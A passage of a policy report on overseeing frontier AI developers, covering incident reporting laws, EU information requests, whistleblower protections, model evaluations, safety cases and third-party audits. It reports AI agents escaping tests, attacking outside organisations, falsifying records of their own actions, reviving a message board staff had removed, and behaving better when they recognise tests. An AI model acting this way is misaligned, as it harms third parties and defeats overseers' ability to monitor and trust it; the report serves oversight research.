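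| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception clause does not require that anyone be harmed. The agents had falsified records of their own actions and set up a new message board after staff took the old one offline. The law's exception for evaluations applies only to this clause, and only if the test was designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so KQED is too broad in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

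OpenAI could reasonably have replied that METR's investigators saw signs that the agents meant to deceive an automated scorer, but not people. It could also have denied that the episode showed a greater risk of a disaster on the scale the act describes. Still, hundreds of agents had just broken into another company while hiding what they did, and that seems a fair example of increased risk. A cautious developer would have reported it, but one that did not might well have persuaded a court that it had no duty to.

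Snow gave his view before METR published its findings about the logs in late August. He acknowledged that the state knew of the incidents only because the companies had voluntarily disclosed them. The state's position therefore rested partly on what OpenAI had chosen to make public by then. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

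New York's definition is almost the same as California's, so the result would probably have been the same even if the RAISE Act had been in force. The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The July 2025 text of the code of practice also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. OpenAI signed the code and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. The company could have objected that the research model was never on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and had taken part. The Commission could not have punished a late report at the time, because its powers to fine developers began on 2 August.

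OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, sooner than any of these rules would have required a report. Reporting rules would have helped more with the earlier warnings. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15 days would have run until 12 July, in the middle of the attack. To catch such warnings, the definition of an incident would have to depend on what a model does, such as acting without permission outside the environment its developer assigned, rather than on how many people it hurts.

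California is moving in that direction. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a definition that includes losses of control like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026), but this would require the legislature to change the act. Singer and colleagues also want the state to receive more information about serious incidents.

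A wider definition would bring more reports, but probably a manageable number. According to the complaint described in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported that many incidents in a year, the state would receive about 400, or roughly eight a week. A small technical team could read that many, especially if minor cases needed only a short log entry.

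### Two incidents that came to light late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

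Delays like these can include both the time before anyone at the company notices an incident and the time the company then takes to tell the people affected. The company can conceal the incident only during the second period.

Anthropic seems mostly to have failed to notice the police tip. It had little to gain from hiding harmless spam, and it disclosed the tip in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its review of test logs that summer looked for incidents like OpenAI's. A model that fills in a public web form doesn't break into anything, so a search for intrusions could easily have missed it. This is still a serious weakness in monitoring, because a more convincing false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

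The Medicare case is harder to judge. OpenAI was not monitoring all its tests in June, and its representative told the August hearing that outside specialists were helping it go through billions of agent actions, so it could have missed the breach for weeks without wishing to hide it. But by late July the company knew that its agents had attacked an outside organisation and was searching for related activity, and an intrusion into a government health system should have been among the first things it looked for. Most likely, OpenAI failed to notice at first. Whether it then withheld the news depends on when its staff first understood what the agent had entered, which the dates of the breach and the disclosure don't show.

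Investigators could settle this question with OpenAI's own records. They would need the earliest automated alert, the record of when an employee first opened the relevant logs, the first message that identified the portal, and the name of whoever decided when to tell the Australian government. If that first message was sent in September, OpenAI was slow to look, but if it was sent in July, someone chose to wait before telling the government.

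Neither incident appears to meet SB 53's definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's proposed amendment to the act, which Engadget reported, concerns models that get past another organisation's security. It would probably cover the Medicare breach but not the police tip.

A deadline that runs from discovery also favours developers that monitor less, because they discover fewer incidents. New York's rule has this weakness too, since its deadline still starts only after the developer learns the facts. A statute could correct this by requiring a developer that discovers an incident late to explain why its monitoring missed it, and by treating a gap in required monitoring as a separate breach.

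### Formal requests

When a developer's reports leave gaps, officials can demand more information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was in a position to know. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

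Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, on safety and security, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor them once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The Commission asked them to provide those summaries and explain how they follow EU copyright rules.

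The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that a reply is optional. According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, although they risk a fine if they answer falsely. Providers of general-purpose models must answer, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they ignore a request or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

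Example Lab could be fined up to 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, for a false statement under the EU AI Act, but at most $1 million under SB 53. Suppose it skipped its $350 million test and told the AI Office that it had run the test. Even if it expected the maximum EU fine when caught, lying would save money on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 29%. Requests for information therefore work best when officials have some other way to check the answers.

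Officials can check a developer's answer by asking several companies the same question, because an unusual answer stands out. Precise questions also help, because a developer asked only whether it monitors its agents can truthfully say yes and reveal little. Officials would learn more by asking for a list of every evaluation since 1 January in which a model could use tools, whether a monitor ran on each, and who approved any exception. If the company has no such list, officials have still learnt something about how it supervises its tests.

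Requests still depend on officials knowing what to ask about, and a developer can answer only part of a question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued in November. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control was higher than any it had disclosed publicly. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases by 16 October, though OpenAI may have counted different things in the two figures. According to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), Bonta complained that OpenAI had not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office.

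These are one side's allegations, but a partial answer usually does give a total without dates, systems or causes. Officials can infer from the total that the records exist, and they should demand those records next. Requests without legal power achieve even less. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". If an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself.

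### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that officials haven't thought to ask about. SB 53 bars a developer from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

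The protection is strong for the people it covers. An employee who sues has to show that speaking up contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way if the employee had not spoken up. Judges can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who reported every month, and share reports with their directors every quarter, except with a director whom the report accuses. This creates a record of what the directors knew, which an investigator could later demand.

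The definition of a covered employee includes only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so contractors do not appear to qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the whole bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach as "very light-touch".

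In the July incident, for example, a member of OpenAI's safety staff who handled the alert of 27 June would probably have qualified for the act's whistleblower protections. An engineer who ran ExploitGym and noticed the message board might not have, and a contractor who maintained the servers would not have. Even the safety specialist would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the message board pointed to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, at a time when nobody outside OpenAI had been hurt. People who fall outside these provisions can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. It helps less when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

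Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes the AI Office's whistleblower tool as a channel for anyone with a professional connection to a model provider, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, follow the progress of their report, and answer officials' questions without giving their names. The AI Office's separate channels for general complaints and for businesses that build on another company's model are not anonymous.

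Anonymity helps someone who does not trust their employer to obey the law, but if only six people knew about an incident, the company may guess who reported it. Officials also find it harder to judge a source they cannot identify, so they should ask for details they can check independently, such as the date of an alert or the name of a document. They can then formally demand the document without revealing that anyone told them about it.

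Whistleblowers can report only what someone inside the company has noticed. An Anthropic employee could not have reported the false police tip in July if nobody there knew about it. Employees may also stay silent when the company discourages them from raising concerns, as California alleges OpenAI did.

A lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if staff are taking their concerns elsewhere. In November more than two dozen sources described safety fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios, even though SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. If the attorney general received little of this directly, officials should find out whether the companies gave employees the clear notice of their rights that the act requires, and whether the act covers the people with the most to report.

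## Testing the models

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It gives officials their own evidence about the model, whereas published frameworks, incident reports, answers to requests and employees' tips give them other people's accounts. The developer still has a lot of influence over the evidence from evaluations, because it supplies the model and usually sets the terms on which outsiders may use it.

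### A test from start to finish

A tester has to begin with a claim that the results could prove false, and "this model is good at hacking" is too vague. In a test published on 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science department, examined the more precise claim that a model could, without help, take control of the most sensitive part of a well-defended company network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in.

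AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does secret commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. The only guidance it received was its objective, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

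The tester then chooses a level of access. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the public versions behave. This suits a test of what the models can do, since an attacker may find a way round the safeguards. A test of whether the safeguards work would need to leave them on.

| Access | What a tester can do | What remains uncertain |
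|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer would | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Model without safeguards | Measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How often the safeguards would stop that person |
| Written reasoning | Look for planned shortcuts, or signs that the model has recognised the test | Whether the reasoning leaves something out |
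| Full internals | Retrain the model, or alter its internal state during a test and see whether its behaviour changes | What most of the internal activity means |

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, and they fix problems unrelated to its ability. In Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

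The last step is to report the uncertainty. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. Twelve successes therefore support a rate above 78% with 95% confidence, but only on this network. AISI listed reasons why real networks might be harder to attack. Zero Energy had no security staff responding to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results. An official can use a report like this to judge whether each flaw made the models look more or less capable.

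### Who can test a model

The AI Office can legally test a model without the developer's agreement. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check compliance when a company's answers to information requests are insufficient. The office may also test a model to investigate systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states, and its request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

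The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* followed in July 2026 with detailed rules. Officials can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can have all the access the developer's own employees have. They can also specify how fast the connection must be, which matters because a slow one could make long tests impossible. The developer may have to switch off any logging that would let it watch the testers.

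The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The people with the most experience of frontier models are likely to have such ties. METR, for example, accepted free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the July attack. These ties don't automatically rule a tester out, so the Commission can still choose an experienced one if it is open about the connection.

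The AI Office has not yet used this power. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the office was still studying companies' replies about their use of outside testers. It had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' escapes, some of which it had learnt about from the press. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and investigations could follow. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler.

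The AI Office's power to test models may not cover every model. EU law generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that the law covers the July incident. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the AI Office might have to wait until a model is released before demanding to test it.

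AISI has no comparable power over developers, yet it has tested more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both agencies as voluntary. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model in the months before the AI Office's powers took effect, but did not get access, while AISI had already tested the model. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received access only in September, five months after Mythos launched.

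Companies give AISI access partly because its experts are useful to them. Needing their permission has not stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome results, as its report on Zero Energy shows. But a company that dislikes a finding can refuse access next time, and outsiders might not hear about the refusal.

The American centre is in a weaker position. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while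 others hope it will bring more money.

In June President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Officials finalised the framework for this voluntary scheme in August, but the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly.

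Private evaluators such as METR also depend on developers for access. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to use outside testers, and the companies that signed September's White House accord promised third-party evaluations. But a company that chooses its tester can also limit the questions the tester asks. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone does not solve this, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that officials could see what each company decided without dictating the decision.

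### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 3,000 independent tasks and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

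A popular model might handle 100 million tasks a day, so a failure rate of 0.1% could mean 100,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure a day on average, the tester would need about 300 million runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

A test of 3,000 runs is affordable. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy, the total would be about $500,000, or 5% of the American centre's yearly budget. With 100 running at once, the test would take 19 days. But 300 million runs would cost about $50 billion, more than Example Lab's revenue. Testing before release can therefore catch common failures, but for very rare ones officials have to rely on safeguards and on monitoring after release.

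The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs were 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always behaved the same way within a scenario, the tester would learn little more from them than from 30 runs, and the upper limit would be nearly 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the model will meet in use. If they are not, the 0.1% limit applies only to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour, for example, rose from 0% to roughly 8% when the model was less able to recognise tests. If just 1% of the 100 million daily tasks differed from the tests in a way that mattered, and the model failed 8% of those, it would fail another 80,000 times a day. Attackers increase this risk because they look for the conditions in which a model fails. Running more of the same tests would not help, because it would only measure the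 failure rate under test conditions more precisely.

### How tests mislead

A test that finds a dangerous ability is usually more reliable than one that finds nothing, because a tester who finds nothing may have given up too soon. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its users. Its experts at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

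A developer may have a reason to stop testing early if its safety framework requires expensive safeguards above a certain score, because a half-hearted test then saves it money. Officials should ask how many hours the testers spent, what tools the model had, and whether its scores were still rising when testing ended. They should also remember that a test covers only one task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, but it had taken part in the real attack on Hugging Face in July.

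Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company installed software in about 11 million diesel vehicles to detect official emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. During a test, the software turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

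Engineers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Regulators could not have found it by repeating the laboratory test. The engineers reported it in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models.

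Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to behave well under test without anyone intending it. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that often resemble tests, and the model may not carry that behaviour over to others. A difference in behaviour between testing and use is therefore not proof of fraud. A dishonest developer could still cheat deliberately, by identifying the tester's account and supplying a more cautious version of the model. The Commission's power to have logging switched off makes this harder, but it does not help when the model itself recognises a test from the wording of the task.

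Simulated tests are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release check of whether the model would attack forbidden targets while working on an ordinary cybersecurity test. Another language model simulated all the systems involved, so no real organisation was at risk. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It may have taken less care because it noticed that the targets were not real. But OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company in similar circumstances two months earlier, so the finding should be taken seriously. If the model had made no unauthorised attacks, the result would have been less convincing, because it might have behaved better only because it suspected a test.

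Testers can change the conditions, as the West Virginia engineers did. They can give the model tasks from real use, both as they are and with obvious signs of a test added, and compare the results. If the model behaves better when the signs are present, only its results without them are a guide to how it normally behaves. Testers with full access can also weaken the model's ability to recognize tests, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

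Tests become obsolete as models improve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Once every run succeeds, a test is saturated, and its success rate can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Differences in time and cost can still distinguish them for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's. Officials should treat a perfect score as a lower bound on a model's ability and start building the next test before they need it.

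Short deadlines make testing harder. Nobody can build a network like Zero Energy within the 30 days that the American scheme allows, so officials need tests that are already built. A dozen runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median would take 21 days one after another. Testers can do the runs at the same time, but reading the results, fixing mistakes like the one in the router, and trying again are harder to speed up. AISI published its Zero Energy results when the public could already use both Astra models. If testers run out of time, their report should list the tests they did not finish, so that officials don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

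### Making the developer prove its case

All these tests rely on outsiders to find the problem. A safety case instead requires the developer to submit a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should write them too (cited in Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, 2026).

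A safety case for OpenAI's July tests might have included the claim that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. That claim would have depended on three others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence an official should expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet or one another | Results of deliberate attempts to escape from the isolated computers | Staff had seen an agent on the internet in late May |
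| If they escape, a monitor will notice | Alerts from rehearsed escapes | The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| Staff will stop the test in time | Records of how staff handled earlier alerts | On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue |

OpenAI could not have supported any of these claims by the time testing resumed on 7 July. An official who had to approve the safety case would have had good reason to refuse. With ordinary information requests, officials have to discover that a test is missing, but in a safety case a missing test leaves part of the argument visibly unsupported.

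Safety cases can still become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because its writers had assumed the Nimrod was already safe. A frontier developer that wants to release a model has an even stronger reason to make that assumption. Officials should therefore pay someone to challenge the safety case, and should require a new one whenever the model or its tools change. For example, a case that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in Zero Energy would have been worthless for GPT-6 Astra.

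### Making the developer bet on its own compliance

Singh and colleagues propose a mechanism in which a provider pays a fee for a licence to enter the market. The licence ties the price the provider may charge, up to a maximum, to its results in the regulator's tests. The regulator sets the terms so that a provider that fails the standard cannot expect to recover more than its fee, whichever licence it chooses, while one that meets the standard can expect a profit. A provider that knows its model falls short therefore has no reason to enter.

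One version works like a series of bets. Suppose the standard is that a model must handle more than 90% of tasks safely, and a provider pays a fee of $10 million. The provider chooses how much to stake on each test, and its balance then changes as follows:

new balance = old balance × (1 + stake × (score − 0.9))

The score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With a stake of 0.5, a pass multiplies the balance by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. For a model that passes 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the provider breaks even on average. The provider loses on average with a worse model and gains with a better one. The table gives the balance after 50 tests if each model passes at its usual rate.

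| Tasks the model handles safely | Passes in 50 tests | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 | $60 million |
| 90% | 45 | $4.5 million |
| 80% | 40 | $0.2 million |

Although the bet is fair, the middle provider usually ends up with less than its fee, because a few lucky runs with very large gains raise the average. Singh and colleagues tried a related licence on two classifiers that identified birds in images. One had learnt to rely on misleading clues in the background, and it never recovered its fee of 15 units. The other, trained to avoid that mistake, reached the maximum of 250.

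The fee appeals to a regulator because a developer has to consider its own test results before paying it. Example Lab would lose $290 million by testing its model properly. If skipping the tests raised its chance of losing the fee from 10% to 60%, a fee above $580 million would make testing worthwhile. The regulator would only need to query the model, though the AI Office can already demand much more.

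Singh and colleagues prove that the mechanism works only for rules under which a provider cannot turn two failing models into a passing one by switching between them at random. Rules with several separate requirements often break this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 90% of those about biological weapons. One model refuses 100% of the first kind and 85% of the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that picks one of them at random for each request refuses 92.5% of each kind and passes. The regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but it will then exclude some honest providers too. It can also replace the separate limits with a weighted average, but then a good score on hacking could make up for a poor one on biological weapons.

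Other limits matter more for frontier developers. A company racing for market share might pay the fee and accept the loss, because the licence does not account for what the company gains from investors or from customers who stay. A catastrophic failure may also be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. The mechanism also assumes that providers know how good their models are and that test results reflect behaviour in use. If a model detected every test and passed them all, its developer could bet on it in good faith and be rewarded as if the model were safe.

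## Using outside auditors

A third-party auditor is an outside body that examines the company developing a model. It checks things that a test of the model cannot show, including whether the developer ran the other tests it had promised, who read the results, and whether anyone had the authority to stop a release. Auditors may test models too, but most of their evidence comes from the company's records and staff. In October 2026 METR reported that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who had deep access to OpenAI, had found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

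Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against judging a whole company from one part of it, which they call an abstraction error. An evaluator could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol thoroughly in June 2026 and learnt nothing about the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, or about the on-call staff who let the tests continue. They want auditors to examine internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. Several contributors work for organisations that would gain from mandatory audits because they evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, but the July incident supports the contributors on this point.

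### An audit from start to finish

Suppose Example Lab promises in its safety framework to test for a month before each release and to monitor every test in which a model uses software tools. The auditor first sets the standard it will judge the company against. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Example Lab could pass a compliance review by promising very little. An adequacy review would catch this, but the auditor would have to make judgements on which experts disagree, and the company could dispute them.

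The auditor should also write down how it interprets any ambiguous promise before it sees the evidence. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor paid by OpenAI would have had a reason to favor OpenAI's interpretation of the framework if it had chosen between the competing interpretations after the release.

The scope of an audit is the list of models, dates, teams and contractors that it covers. A developer can improve the result by leaving something off the list, so the auditor needs to check that the list is complete. One way is to add up the computing time used by the listed training runs and tests, and compare the total with the computing time the company paid for. A large unexplained difference may mean that the developer left out a model. Contractors belong on the list because a contractor's mistake let Claude out of Anthropic's tests.

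Next, the auditor collects documents and interviews staff. Alert logs, release checklists and messages from the time are better evidence than a summary written for the audit. Interviews can help show whether people follow the written procedures. The auditor might ask several engineers, separately, who can stop a test at three in the morning. If they name different people, the company has no working procedure, even if its framework describes one. For material too sensitive to copy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. Someone would have to check the AI's summaries, since the AI agents that read transcripts for METR after the July attack made errors.

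Auditors can't read everything, so they have to sample. If Example Lab ran 1,000 tests with tools last year, for example, an auditor might pick 60 at random.

| Tests that ran without a monitor | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 1 | 6% |

A random sample of tests is likely to reveal a bad habit but can miss a single bad decision, which may be the one that matters. The auditor should therefore also deliberately include some tests, such as those of the strongest models, those run with safeguards switched off, and those that raised an alert. The auditor should draw the random sample itself, because a company that selects the files can tidy them first.

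An auditor's report should separate what the auditor found sound, what it found broken, and what it could not check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much the auditor took on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with auditors seeing more confidential material and assessing the whole organisation. At level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, a clean report cannot rule out that a developer is hiding something important.

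Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding that Example Lab monitors all its tests might lapse when the company moves the tests to a new computer system. Last, the auditor returns to see whether the company fixed each fault, and reports any recommendation that the company rejected, along with the company's reasons.

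### The new audit laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

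The audit mainly checks compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report must name the staff involved and describe the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it. The clause sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear late.

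Once the developer receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, on the same grounds as in California. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. Yet the act exempts full reports that officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them. Under the act as written, an auditor could find a serious failure, and the officials who could punish it might receive a report with that finding redacted. Giving those officials a right to read the full report in confidence would be a simple fix.

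On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Auditors may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Their reports must disclose gaps in the evidence or access they had, and they must keep supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

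An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later.

The other law concerns Independent Verification Organizations, auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary.

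| | Illinois | California, AB 1405 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year, if it is large | No | No |
| Who may pay the auditor? | The developer | The company under audit | The company under assessment, at market rates |
| Who receives the report? | The public and officials, with redactions | The company | The act sets no general rule, but each organisation sends officials a yearly account of its methods |
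| What can happen to a bad auditor? | The audit clause sets no penalty | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of designation |

Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares Illinois's move from self-reporting to outside checks with the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Other American governments are considering similar measures. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large frontier developers to use them. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

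### Private regulators under public licence

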